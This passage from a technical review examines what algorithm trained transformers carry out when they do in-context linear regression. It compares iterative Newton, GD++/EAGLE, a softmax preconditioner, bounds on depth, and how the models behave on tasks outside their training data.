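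With 12 layers, the construction completes four Newton steps, whereas the trained network's last layers best match about 21. The construction would need 29 layers to complete 21 steps. On a typical prompt with 40 examples, where κ is about 34, four Newton steps remove 1 per cent of the error in the weakest direction, while 12 plain GD steps remove 30 per cent. A 12-layer network would therefore do better with one gradient step per layer than with this version of Newton's method, which becomes the better choice at about 17 layers.

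The construction also uses the labels later than the trained network does. Until the construction's last five layers, the position of the new input holds only x and Tx, so a readout there could do no better than always predicting zero. In the trained network, readouts from the middle layers already predict well. The trained network therefore cannot be following this construction, even at a faster pace. If it computes an inverse at all, it must use the labels while still computing it.

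Fu and colleagues also varied the size of the hidden state in 12-layer networks with one head. Networks with 32 or 64 numbers per position could reproduce OLS in 20 dimensions, while smaller ones failed. They note that this agrees with their theorem, which requires a size proportional to the dimension. The agreement is weak support for Newton's method, since a network running GD would also need room for the 20 numbers in x. Also, 32 numbers are too few to hold x and Tx separately.

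### Shorter constructions and trained linear networks

The number of layers a construction needs depends partly on how cleverly it is designed. A 2023 construction by Giannou and co-authors used 13 layers for one Newton step. A year later, Giannou and colleagues needed only two layers of linear attention for any square matrix, and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. Their regression network performs k Newton steps in k + 3 layers, so 12 layers would give nine steps. Part of the reduction comes from including identity matrices in the prompt as working space, which ordinary regression prompts do not contain.

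Giannou and colleagues also trained networks with one to six layers of linear attention on ten-dimensional problems with 50 examples. To see what function each network had learned, they varied one coordinate of a test input and plotted the output. Within the range of the training data, the curves lay between those of ordinary Newton and the third-order version, which cubes the residual, when both methods took one step per layer. The networks therefore gained somewhat more than one Newton step per layer. Retrained readouts cannot explain this result, because each depth had its own trained network. However, the comparison relies on plotted curves, and performance stopped improving after about four layers, which they attribute to the difficulty of training deeper linear networks.

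Their paper extends the construction to logistic regression, where the labels are yes-or-no answers and the best weights have no closed formula. The Hessian now depends on the current weights, so every step of Newton's method requires a new matrix inversion. In the construction, one step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k is the number of iterations spent on the inversion, so even a single iteration means 13 layers. On five-dimensional problems with 26 examples, the trained transformers came close to Newton's solutions in far fewer layers, so the layer count of a hand-built network is again a poor estimate of the depth a trained one needs.

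### Layers that change only the labels

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) gives lower bounds on the number of attention layers a network needs to solve a whole class of regression problems with one set of weights. The class contains all noiseless problems in which the eigenvalues of S lie between two fixed limits. Let κ be the upper limit divided by the lower one. If the layers may change only the labels, as in the gradient-descent construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the depth must grow at least as fast as √κ. If the layers may also change the inputs, the lower bound falls to log κ.

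The proof rescales a single prompt by multiplying all the example inputs and labels by √c and leaving the new input unchanged. S becomes cS, but w stays the same, so the correct answer does not change. With linear attention, the network's answer is a polynomial in c. At c = 0 the examples are all zero, and so is the network's answer. For the network to solve every rescaled prompt, this polynomial must rise from zero to the correct value by c = 1 and then stay nearly constant up to c = κ. Chebyshev's theory of polynomials shows that this requires a degree of at least about √κ.

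The bound on depth follows from how fast layers can raise the degree. If the inputs stay fixed, each layer multiplies by S once more, so L layers reach degree L in c. If the layers also rewrite the inputs, the queries, keys and values all rise in degree. A linear attention layer multiplies the three, so it can triple the degree. L layers can then reach degree 3ᴸ in the numbers of the prompt, or (3ᴸ − 1)/2 in c, so the required depth is only logarithmic in κ.

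The table gives the smallest depths, calculated with the exact Chebyshev formula, at which this argument permits a worst-case error of a quarter or less. The last column gives the depth at which Fu and colleagues' construction reaches the same accuracy.

| κ | Only labels change: at least | Inputs change too: at least | Newton in k + 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 5 | 36 |
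| 1,000,000 | 1,032 | 7 | 49 |

Chebyshev iteration attains the bound for networks that change only the labels. The version that Gatmiry and colleagues prove uses a different step size in each layer and needs no momentum term. When the inputs may change too, Newton's method and the GD++ rule that Lutz and colleagues analysed match the bound only in its growth with log κ. The construction uses about seven times as many layers as the minimum. Nobody has shown that the minimum is attainable, because a few layers have too few weights to produce every polynomial of such a high degree.

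Gatmiry and colleagues also state both bounds for ReLU attention. This extension is sound when the inputs are fixed, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. When layers change the inputs, the ReLU acts on sums of different powers of c, so the output is only piecewise polynomial in c. The paper's proof does not cover this case.

The κ in these bounds measures the range of scales across prompts, not the condition number of any one prompt. Every prompt in the proof could have S = cI, which is easy to solve on its own, but the same weights have to work for every scale c. CG would avoid this difficulty by computing its step size from each prompt, but that takes division, which linear attention cannot perform. Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments on depth also varied the scale across prompts. They used covariances sI, with s drawn between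 1 and an upper limit of 2, 4 or 8, and found that wider ranges required more layers. These ranges are too narrow to show whether the required depth grows as √κ or log κ, and their networks changed only the labels.

The polynomial argument gives a test of the trained network. For prompts with 20 examples in 20 dimensions and identity covariance, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the best polynomial of degree L leaves an average squared error of 1/(L + 1), where always answering zero scores 1. Twelve layers that change only the labels, with the same coefficients for every prompt, would therefore leave an error of at least 7.7 per cent. The 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues had an error of 2 per cent at this length, which would take 49 such layers. The law is only approximate in 20 dimensions, but a nearly fourfold difference is hard to attribute to that. The difference is evidence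 against both plain GD and Chebyshev iteration at one step per layer. A network this accurate must either rewrite its inputs or adapt its coefficients to the prompt, as CG does.

### Counting degrees against three steps per layer

Giannou and colleagues explain their trained networks' behavior by counting the powers of S that each method can reach. If a linear network receives S directly, one layer can produce powers up to S³, and two layers up to S⁹. Newton's method reaches S³ after one step and S⁷ after two, while the third-order version reaches S⁵ and S¹⁷. At one step per layer, linear attention therefore has slightly more capacity than Newton's method and less than the third-order version, which agrees with the position of the measured curves.

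The same count limits how many Newton steps a layer can perform exactly. Each layer can triple the degree and each Newton step roughly doubles it, so the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 steps per layer. For a full prompt, the prediction has degree 2ᵏ⁺² + 1 in the prompt's numbers after k Newton steps from αS, and degree 2t + 1 after t GD steps. The next table compares the resulting limits with the Newton steps that Fu and colleagues found to match best, judging by similarity of errors on identity-covariance data.

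| Linear attention layers | Highest degree | Exact GD steps, at most | Exact Newton steps, at most | Newton steps matched by the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 243 | 121 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 1,093 | 9 | 14 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 9,841 | 12 | 20 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 265,720 | 17 | 21 |

By layer 5, the trained network matches more Newton steps than linear attention could carry out exactly. But the best match has a similarity of only about 0.98, and a polynomial of much lower degree can make very similar predictions. Newton's method from αS makes particularly little progress for its degree. After 14 steps, its polynomial has the same degree as that of 32,768 GD steps, but it makes only about as much progress in the weak directions as 107 GD steps.

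Measured in GD steps, the trained network stays within the limit on these data. Layer 7 best matches about 250 GD steps, and seven linear attention layers could perform up to 1,093. The growth per layer is also within the limit. Three Newton steps from αS correspond to a 2.8-fold increase in the number of GD steps, and a linear attention layer can roughly triple that number. When Newton's method starts from αI, each step doubles the number of GD steps, so the network gains about 1.5 such Newton steps per layer, just under the limit of 1.6.

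On ill-conditioned data, layer 7 matches at least 1,400 GD steps, which is above the limit. This result is still compatible with linear attention, because a Chebyshev polynomial of far lower degree can resolve equally small eigenvalues. "Three Newton steps per layer" therefore describes how quickly the predictions improve, since a single layer of linear attention could not perform three exact Newton updates.

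Softmax and the feed-forward parts could make literal updates at that pace possible, since the limit of 1.6 does not apply to the real network, which has them. *NLAFormer* (Ma, Gao and Ng, 2025) proves that a standard transformer can approximate the basic operations of linear algebra in one or two layers each. To imitate linear attention with softmax, it adds a position with a very high score, which absorbs almost all the weight. The weights on the other positions then vary almost linearly with their scores, and a second head removes the constant part. The feed-forward part can approximate products and quotients of the numbers at one position. With division, the network is no longer restricted to computing polynomials, so the degree count no longer limits it. CG also needs division to adapt its steps to the prompt, and *NLAFormer* combines these operations into a transformer that can learn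 CG.

A wide enough network may need hardly any depth. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) shows that a network which only averages features over the examples can compute the OLS solution if it has d(d + 3)/2 features, namely the distinct entries of S and the d entries of Xᵀy. In 20 dimensions there are 230 of these, which would fit into the trained transformer's 256-number hidden state. A wide enough feed-forward part could then approximate the solution in a single layer.

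The trained networks probably do not work this way, since their predictions improve gradually and a hidden state of 32 numbers is enough. But because a GPT-2 network could work this way, the polynomial bounds do not apply to it without further assumptions about its width and weights.

### Two results that tie depth to gradient steps

Two results from 2026 appear to favour first-order rates in standard transformers. Young studies neural processes, networks trained to imitate Gaussian-process regression. To predict, they must apply the inverse of a kernel matrix K, which lists the similarity of every pair of examples, to the labels. If the similarity is the ordinary dot product, K equals XXᵀ and has the same positive eigenvalues as S, so the problem is as hard as linear regression. Young states that a transformer needs on the order of √κ log(1/ε) layers, where κ is the condition number of K,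 and that this many are enough. The lower bound, which would rule out a second-order rate, is meant to hold for any width and even if attention adapts to the hidden states.

Young starts with the derivative of the output with respect to the labels, at the point where all labels are zero. Because the correct prediction is linear in the labels, this derivative has to approximate the inverse of K. Young then writes the derivative as a polynomial of degree at most 2L in a single attention matrix and tests that polynomial on kernel matrices that differ only in their smallest eigenvalue. Chebyshev's theory again implies that the number of layers must scale with √κ.

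The proof's weak point is that it uses a single attention matrix for all layers. Setting the labels to zero stops attention from depending on the labels, but attention can still depend on inputs that earlier layers have rewritten. In the Newton construction, later layers compare x with Txⱼ instead of xⱼ, so the attention matrix changes between layers even when every label is zero. The coefficients of Young's polynomial also depend on the inputs, yet the proof holds them fixed while the kernel matrix changes. The argument therefore supports the √κ bound for networks whose attention pattern stays the same from layer to layer. This is essentially the case where layers change only the labels, and in that case the argument agrees with Gatmiry and colleagues.

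Young's results on convolutional networks also show how much such bounds depend on the set-up. If the examples lie on a periodic grid and the filters are as wide as the grid, a single layer can apply the inverse exactly for any κ. The filter can store the inverse because the kernel and the grid are fixed in advance.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) derives gradient descent (GD) in a different way. For Gaussian inputs, the softmax-weighted average of the inputs converges to a multiple of Σq as the prompt grows, where q is the vector that the inputs are compared with. If the keys and queries read the inputs and the values read the labels, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the head performs one GD step on the population error, which is the error averaged over the whole distribution rather than over the examples in the prompt. K such layers approximate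 K steps.

Xu and Fang set the weights by hand, so their result shows only that such weights exist. Their layers leave the inputs unchanged by design, so L layers can do at most L multiplications by Σ. The proof assumes that the long-prompt approximation is accurate at every position, even the earliest ones, which have only a few examples before them.

In the paper's test, the output of an eight-layer stack with these fixed weights came close to that of eight population GD steps once the prompt contained a few hundred examples. The step size was only 0.01, so unless the covariance has eigenvalues well above one, eight such steps recover at most 8 per cent of the solution, and a single step eight times as large would give nearly the same answer.

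Long prompts also remove the difficulty of the identity-covariance experiments, which comes from having few examples. A theorem about the long-prompt limit therefore has little bearing on prompts with 20 or 40 examples.

The limit does not favour gradient descent over Newton's method either. Suppose each position holds x and Tx, and a softmax head uses x as the query and the vectors Txⱼ as keys and values. The same convergence result for Gaussian inputs then gives a multiple of TΣTx, which is the term the Newton update needs. In this setting, whether softmax layers converge at the Newton rate or the gradient descent rate therefore depends on whether the weights make them rewrite the inputs in this way.

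## What the layers compute when their weights are read

To find out what a trained network computes, researchers have to work out each layer's function from its weights, because depth bounds and heatmaps do not show it. They have done this for several small networks, most with linear attention and no feed-forward parts. The deeper ones change the example inputs from layer to layer, and with linear attention this gives them a second-order rate. This computation is neither plain GD nor the Newton update M ← 2M − MSM.

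### The GD++ update

von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ to match their trained networks with several layers. Each layer still subtracts from the labels the part that a gradient step has fitted. It also replaces every input x, including the new one, by

x ← x − γSx,

where γ is a small positive number and S is computed from the current inputs. One linear attention head can do both. The queries and keys are the inputs, as before. If the values are the labels, the head produces the gradient step. If they are the inputs, it produces Sx. The head can carry both kinds of value at once in different parts of the vector.

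The update turns an eigenvalue λ of S into λ(1 − γλ)², which is how it improves the conditioning.

The evidence that training finds this rule is stronger for a network that repeats one layer than for a network with five different layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same layer twice. GD++ with a single step size and a single γ reproduced its predictions almost perfectly, and averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones did not hurt performance. For the five-layer network, they had to tune a step size and a γ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions again agreed closely, but averaging the weights increased the loss. The five-layer network therefore behaves like GD++, but it is less certain that its weights match the construction.

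They also read γ from the weights of two-layer networks. With 25 examples in ten dimensions, γ was 0.099, and the eigenvalues of S ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 over 10,000 prompts. With these values, one application of the formula reduces the ratio between the ends of the range from 80 to 16. An eigenvalue equal to 1/γ would become zero, and its direction would be lost. In all four settings they examined, the trained γ was small enough to keep the observed eigenvalues below 1/γ.

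### Why the rule has a second-order rate

von Oswald and colleagues explained the speed-up by the falling condition number but did not derive a rate. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ with suitable constants needs only about log κ + log log(1/ε) layers. They offer the theorem as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like behavior that Fu and colleagues had measured.

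The proof follows the singular values of X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of S. If each layer sets γ to one third of 1/λmax, a singular value σ becomes

σ(1 − σ²/(3σmax²)).

In the earlier example with κ = 100, with the singular values scaled to 1 and 0.1, the first layer reduces the larger one by a third, to 0.667, and the smaller one only to 0.0997. The table shows the effect of more such layers. Its last column, calculated from the update rule, gives the share of the solution still missing in the weak direction if every layer also takes a gradient step of size 1/λmax.

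| Layers applied | Ratio of the singular values | Error left in the weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 99% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 97% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 92% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 6 | 1.18 | 36% |
| 7 | 1.04 | 10% |
| 8 | 1.002 | 0.7% |
| 9 | 1.000004 | 0.002% |

While the ratio is large, each layer divides it by about 1.5, and so divides κ by about 2.25. This first phase takes a number of layers proportional to log κ. The second phase depends on the factor of one third, which makes the curve σ(1 − σ²/(3σmax²)) peak at σmax. Because the curve is flat there, singular values slightly below the largest become almost equal to it. If the ratio exceeds 1 by a small amount δ, the next layer reduces the excess to about 1.5δ². This repeated squaring produces the log log(1/ε) term.

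In the version that Vladymyrov and colleagues analyze, every layer except the last only reconditions the inputs. The last layer takes one gradient step, which is enough because the loss by then curves almost equally in every direction. Trained networks take a gradient step in every layer, which saves only about one layer in this example but lets the intermediate layers make useful predictions. The networks that Fu and colleagues study also make useful predictions at intermediate layers, but the Newton construction in the same paper does not.

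GD++ brings the error below 0.001 in nine layers here, while iterative Newton takes 10 or 17 steps, depending on its starting point. A transformer needs only one head and no extra storage to implement GD++, because the transformed inputs overwrite the old ones.

A network running GD++ would also produce a heatmap much like the published ones. During the warm-up, a Newton step from αS lowers the smallest resolved eigenvalue by a factor of about 1.4. A GD++ layer with the proof's constants lowers it by a factor of 2.25, or 2.3 Newton steps. With the larger γ that von Oswald and colleagues read from trained weights, the factor is about five, or 4.6 Newton steps. The measured rates, three steps per layer on identity-covariance data and somewhat more than four on ill-conditioned data, lie between 2.3 and 4.6. The linear relation between layers and Newton steps could therefore come from a network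 that runs GD++ instead of Newton's method.

### How far trained networks use it

Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained networks of one to seven layers on prompts with 20 examples in ten dimensions. Some networks could learn only the constants of GD++, while others could use full weight matrices. Without label noise, the GD++ networks reached a loss of 1.77 with one layer, 0.34 with two, 0.019 with three, 0.0001 with four and 0.0000001 with five. The networks with full matrices did only about as well despite their extra freedom, reaching 0.012 with three layers and 0.0002 with four.

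Each depth had its own trained network, so these figures do not depend on layer readouts. They also rule out a first-order explanation. The polynomial argument that bounds networks with fixed inputs shows that four layers could reduce the one-layer loss by a factor of at most about ten if they only change the labels and use the same coefficients for every prompt. The trained networks reduced it by a factor of more than 10,000. Each added layer reduces the loss by a larger factor than the one before, up to the fifth layer, after which the factor is smaller. At seven layers the loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹², where the rounding of single-precision arithmetic probably limits it.

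The learned rule changes when the labels are noisy. When the noise level varied between 0 and 5 across prompts, the GD++ networks stopped improving after three layers, at a loss of 0.34. Networks with two more constants per layer reached 0.047 with seven layers, slightly better than ridge regression with a tuned estimate of the noise. One of the extra terms shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on their overall size. The other uses the labels to change the inputs, which in effect shortens the gradient steps when a prompt is noisy. Neither GD nor iterative Newton on noiseless least squares has a counterpart to these operations, so comparing the networks only with those solvers would not have revealed them.

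### EAGLE

Lutz and colleagues give the most complete reading of a fast linear network, which they trained to fill in a missing matrix block. Each matrix was 20 × 20, and the network had to supply the lower-right 2 × 2 block. As a regression problem, the visible part contains 18 examples, each with 18 input numbers and two labels, and two new inputs without labels. The matrices had rank 10 before the researchers added noise to half of them. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was around 1,000, so κ for S was about a million.

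To extract the algorithm, they multiplied each layer's query and key matrices together, and did the same with the value and output matrices. They set small entries of the products to zero, replaced the remaining entries with a few distinct values, and checked that predictions did not get worse. Reducing eight attention heads to one had little effect. What remained was almost diagonal, with three free numbers per layer. Inserting these matrices into the attention formula gives the update that Lutz and colleagues call EAGLE (Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation). For the examples it reads

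X ← X − γXS and r ← r − ηXXᵀr,

where r contains the part of the labels not yet explained. The new input x and its prediction ŷ change in step:

x ← x − γSx and ŷ ← ŷ + ηxᵀXᵀr.

This is the GD++ update, as Lutz and colleagues acknowledge.

After each of four layers, the mean squared difference between the extracted rule and the trained network, taken over all the numbers in the hidden state and averaged over ten training runs, was never above 6 × 10⁻⁴. That is a typical difference of about 0.02 per number, while the matrix entries typically start at about 0.3. The rule therefore describes the internal state well, though not exactly. This match is much stronger evidence about mechanism than similar predictions would be, because two different algorithms would rarely agree on every intermediate number.

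Lutz and colleagues prove a rate of log κ + log log(1/ε) for EAGLE, by essentially the same argument about singular values. The layer count in their appendix contains the term (3/5) ln κ, which is too small. Each layer divides κ by at most 2.25, so the term should be about 1.2 ln κ, but the growth is still logarithmic. The theorem uses γ = 1/(3λmax) and η = 1/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue for the prompt being solved. The trained values of γ and η were about 1/Λ and 1.9/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue in a whole training batch. The trained γ matches the theorem's only for prompts whose λmax is a third of Λ, so the proved rate applies to the network only approximately.

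In a separate test, the researchers ran the extracted solver on 240-dimensional problems and increased the ratio of singular values from 10² to 10⁵. The number of iterations grew with the logarithm of this ratio. At a ratio of 10⁴, EAGLE needed about a hundred times fewer iterations than CG. Without rounding errors, CG would finish within 240 iterations, so those errors must account for a large part of EAGLE's advantage. Each EAGLE iteration also takes about 240 times as many multiplications as a CG iteration, because it multiplies whole matrices. The solver also calculated λmax for each problem, which the network cannot do. The test therefore confirms the rule's convergence rate, but it does not show that the trained network would keep that rate on such problems.

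In a variant of the experiment, Lutz and colleagues divided the data among several attention heads, as if each part were on a different computer. Training produced the same update within each head, but each head could now recondition only its own part of the inputs, so the combined problem could stay ill-conditioned. The number of layers needed then grows as log(1/ε) times a factor that depends on how much the parts overlap, which is geometric convergence. A convergence test would therefore classify the same learned rule as second-order in one network and geometric in another.

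### Newton–Schulz conditioning or preconditioned gradient descent

The two groups that proved the fast rate disagree about what to call the update. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe it as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues reject the name GD++ and call the method "closer to a Newton-Schulz conditioning loop wrapped around direct prediction".

Their best argument concerns the inputs. With the constants of the theorem, and with the largest singular value rescaled to 1 after every layer, the inputs change by

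X ← ½X(3I − XᵀX).

This is a known Newton–Schulz iteration, but it differs from the one in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. The difference is easier to see with a single number s in place of the matrix S. Their iteration becomes m ← 2m − sm², which is Newton's method for solving 1/m = s, and m converges to the inverse of s. EAGLE's input update corresponds to p ← ½p(3 − sp²), which is Newton's method for solving 1/p² = s, and p converges to the inverse square root of s. After many layers, EAGLE has in effect multiplied the original inputs by S to the power −½, up to a constant, without computing the inverse of S as a separate matrix.

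Lutz and colleagues add that earlier work treated conditioning as preparation for the gradient step, whereas the trained network does both in every layer. They also object that gradient descent optimizes a parameter, but nothing in the network's training indicates that a weight vector exists.

The case for the other name rests on an exact identity. Let P be the product of all the factors I − γS applied so far, each with its own layer's γ and S. The current inputs are then XP, where X again means the original inputs, and the label update is equivalent to

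w ← w − ηP²(Sw − Xᵀy).

The bracket is the gradient of the original squared error, so this is a gradient step preconditioned by P². Vladymyrov and colleagues prove more generally that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a weight vector, however the transformer was trained. Lutz and colleagues also give a version of EAGLE that updates a weight matrix by gradient steps, and state that it produces the same predictions. This weakens their objection about the missing parameter.

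Gradient descent and Newton's method therefore each describe half of what a layer does. The layer updates the labels with a gradient step and the inputs with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which makes the gradient steps effective. The narrow hypothesis, that each layer performs one plain gradient descent step, is false for these networks. The broad hypothesis, that the forward pass performs some gradient-based optimization, holds for them even though they converge at a second-order rate, so such a rate is not evidence against it.

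### A softmax network with a different rule

Softmax makes weights harder to interpret, even in one layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match one GD step, but two heads came much closer. They saw in the weights that the unwanted parts of the two heads had almost equal size and opposite signs, so these parts cancelled and left an approximation of linear attention.

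In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied softmax networks of up to 30 layers, with one head per layer and no feed-forward parts. Each prompt contained 15 noiseless examples in 15 dimensions, which makes the regression problem very ill-conditioned. They adapted a technique from *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), which had made the layers of classification networks readable by enforcing the symmetries of the task. Rotating the input coordinates doesn't change the answer to a regression problem, and neither does replacing the examples with rotated combinations of themselves, as long as the labels are combined in the same way. During training, they applied fresh random rotations of both kinds before every attention layer and reversed them afterwards, so that the network could not base its computation on arbitrary coordinates.

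The trained weights again had a simple form, with only two numbers per layer. One, call it c, scales the similarities between examples before the softmax. The other, a, scales what the layer adds. Each layer multiplies the inputs and the labels from the left by the same matrix:

X ← CX and y ← Cy, where C = I + aUᵀ softmax(cUXXᵀUᵀ)U

and U is the random rotation of the examples.

The update resembles the elimination method for simultaneous equations. Each example is an equation, xᵢᵀw = yᵢ, and adding a multiple of one equation to another leaves the solution unchanged. The layer likewise adds a combination of the example inputs to the new input x, and the same combination of their labels to the label slot ŷ. The difference xᵀw − ŷ therefore stays the same in every layer, and at the start it equals the correct answer. If the layers shrink x to zero, the label slot contains the answer with its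 sign reversed.

This computation differs from both GD++ and iterative Newton. GD++ transforms the coordinates of the inputs and removes the explained part of the labels, while the softmax network combines whole examples and keeps them consistent with the original w. The softmax network still improves the conditioning. Its median condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, although it sometimes rose again near the end. The improvement usually occurred when a and c had opposite signs and |a| was below 1, as in 80 per cent of the layers. In the typical layer of this kind, the condition number fell on 95.5 per cent of the test prompts. If a is positive and c negative, for instance, the layer adds to each example mainly the examples that point away from it, which reduces their overlap.

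A network reduced to the two numbers per layer closely matched the original network's predictions (R² above 0.98). Its mean squared error differed by 0.0064, which is small compared with a label variance of 1 but may not be small compared with the error of an accurate network.

The researchers also compared the predictions with those of GD and CG, giving each solver one step per network layer. The network's error fell with depth along a different curve from either solver's. At 30 layers, the errors of separately trained groups of networks correlated at about 0.8 with each other and at less than 0.5 with those of GD or CG. The form of the weights shows that the update isn't Newton's. The error curves alone could not have shown this, because the baselines included neither iterative Newton nor GD++.

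The condition number also falls slowly. It drops from 3,000 to 10 over at most 30 layers, which could be a factor of only 1.2 per layer, whereas GD++ with the constants from its proof would need about seven layers for the same drop. The network's random rotations supply the mixing that lets small corrections reach every direction, so an ordinary softmax transformer, which has no such rotations, might learn something else.

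The researchers turned the mechanism into a general algorithm called RAPID (Randomized Anytime Preconditioning by Iterative Dynamics), which requires no trained network. It mixes the rows and columns of a matrix at random, then adds to each row a small multiple of the row with which it has the lowest entry, and repeats. On four families of 1,024-dimensional matrices with a condition number near 10,000, 500 steps reduced the condition number to between 4.8 and 6.1. In one family, the number of CG iterations needed afterwards fell from 319 to 10. Since a RAPID step takes at least as much computation as a CG iteration, the method is worthwhile only for solving many problems with the same matrix.

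For an idealized version of RAPID, they proved that the expected number of steps to reach a condition number of 2 is proportional to log κ times a factor slightly larger than the dimension. This is relevant to the inference from rates because a method built from random mixing and row additions has the logarithmic dependence on κ that researchers associate with Newton's method. The theorem does not cover the log log(1/ε) term, which concerns accuracy once the problem is well-conditioned.

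### Division by layer normalization

A network can also avoid iteration if one of its components can divide, as layer normalization can. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a two-layer network that uses layer normalization to approximate the slope of a least-squares line, which is the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. The idea of using layer normalization to divide comes from Akyürek and colleagues.

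The first layer subtracts the means from the inputs and labels. The second computes the covariance times the centred input and puts it in two of the four numbers at each position, with opposite signs. It puts the variance V and −V in the other two. The first pair is scaled to be tiny, so the standard deviation of the four numbers is almost exactly V/√2. Layer normalization divides every number by that standard deviation, and so divides the covariance term by the variance.

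Hagiwara then trained ten such networks to reproduce the least-squares prediction from 50 noisy examples, with a penalty that pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. The test was again the correlation between the reciprocals of the standard deviation and the variance, which exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs. In one of these, a single number in the last layer accounted for most of the output, and its correlation with the exact least-squares prediction was 0.99 in absolute value. However, the correlation between the two reciprocals was only 0.51 in the most accurate of the ten networks, so that network probably computed the prediction in another way. In the later study with masked attention, Hagiwara concedes that the earlier trained network is not fully explained.

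The example is small, and its one-variable formula does not extend easily to 20 variables, where the division becomes a matrix inversion. But the 12-layer network of Fu and colleagues belongs to the GPT-2 family, whose standard design includes layer normalization, while the linear networks behind GD++ and EAGLE have none. A layer that can divide could, for example, set its step size from the prompt instead of using a fixed one learned from the training data.

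### Changed inputs as a marker

The weight studies suggest measuring something different, namely whether the layers change the example inputs. In linear attention, this matters more than whether we call the algorithm Newton's method or GD. Gatmiry and colleagues' lower bound shows that if the inputs stay fixed, the depth needed must grow at least as fast as √κ. Every linear network discussed here that converges at a second-order rate changes its inputs.

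*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) fits the same division. It studies a single layer of linear attention that uses chain of thought (CoT), meaning that it generates intermediate steps. These steps are successive estimates of w, and the layer can read each one when it produces the next. The examples in the prompt do not change. Training produces the heavy-ball method, which uses momentum to accelerate gradient descent but is still first-order, and needs on the order of √κ steps at best.

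Changed inputs alone are weak evidence, though, because inputs can change for reasons unrelated to an iterative solver. Hagiwara's construction subtracts the mean from the inputs, and when inputs and labels have separate positions, a layer may change the hidden state only to bring each pair together. A better measure is the condition number of the transformed inputs after every layer. Under GD it would stay constant, and under GD++ it would fall by a roughly constant factor per layer until it approached 1. The Newton construction of Fu and colleagues keeps the original inputs in place next to the vectors Tx, so one would have to look for Tx separately.

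This measure would separate networks that solve the original problem with better steps from those that turn it into an easier problem, which a heatmap of predictions cannot do. It would not identify the algorithm, because the softmax network also reduces the condition number, and does so by combining examples.

None of these studies reads the weights of the 12-layer network behind the Newton comparison. That network spreads each input over 256 numbers whose roles are unknown, and its causal attention gives each position a different set of examples. To test whether the network relies on reconditioned inputs, one could find the part of the hidden state that represents the inputs, reset it to its original value after every layer, and measure the convergence again. If the network does rely on them, convergence should slow to the rate of a first-order method. If the rate hardly changes, the speed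 must come from something else, such as coefficients that adapt to the prompt.

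## Results on other tasks, outside the training data and at high precision

A general solver keeps working when the problem changes. It accepts inputs and labels of any size, and more steps make its answer more accurate until rounding error sets a limit. A network fitted to its training prompts may not do this. Changing the problem is therefore a useful way to test whether a network has learned a general solver, even when nobody has managed to interpret its weights.

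### Labels from small neural networks

Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels that are not linear in the input. For each prompt, a small network with its own random weights produced the labels:

y = aᵀReLU(Wx + v) + b.

The transformer's error again fell superlinearly from layer to layer, and the number of GD steps that matched each layer again grew exponentially. When Fu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the fast convergence began only after the first five layers, which they describe as preprocessing. On both tasks, the transformer's predictions resembled those of GD much less than they did on linear regression. Fu and colleagues suggest that many different small networks may fit the same examples, so the transformer and GD may reach different solutions.

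These results weaken the case for inferring an algorithm from an error curve. Iterative Newton inverts S, but the inverse of S does not solve these tasks, because the unknown W and v are inside the ReLU. The transformer still produces the kind of curve that was taken as evidence for a second-order method on linear regression. The exponential match with GD is also weaker evidence here, because GD's step count no longer follows from κ. Similarity is low throughout, so the best-matching step may only be the closest of several poor matches.

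The transformer could still be using a linear solver. Its early layers might turn the inputs into suitable nonlinear features, and its later layers might run linear regression on those features. This would explain the late start with tanh, but Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Depth as adaptive inference

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) offers a rival account of what depth is for. Raj and Reddy keep the labels linear and change the distribution of w. In their theory, each layer can pass only d numbers between positions, and each number is an average over the examples that measures w along one direction. A network with L layers therefore makes dL measurements. A one-layer network with the same total must fix them all in advance, whereas a deep network's later measurements can depend on earlier results.

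Whether this freedom helps depends on the prior, the distribution w is drawn from. If the prior is Gaussian, the uncertainty left after a measurement depends on the measurement's direction but not on its result. The best directions are therefore known in advance, and L layers with d measurements each do no better than one layer with dL measurements.

Raj and Reddy constructed a prior for which depth does help. They arrange the coordinates of w as a binary tree, and w is non-zero only along one path from the root to a leaf. The sign of each coordinate on the path shows which branch to follow next. With eight levels, there are 255 coordinates and 256 possible vectors. An adaptive network measures the root first, then uses each sign to choose the next coordinate to measure. Without noise, eight measurements identify w.

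A one-layer network has no access to the path. It can measure the sum of all the coordinates on a level, which still reveals the sign, but noise from the other coordinates weakens the signal. At the noise level Raj and Reddy chose, these measurements resolve about three levels, while adaptive ones resolve between five and six.

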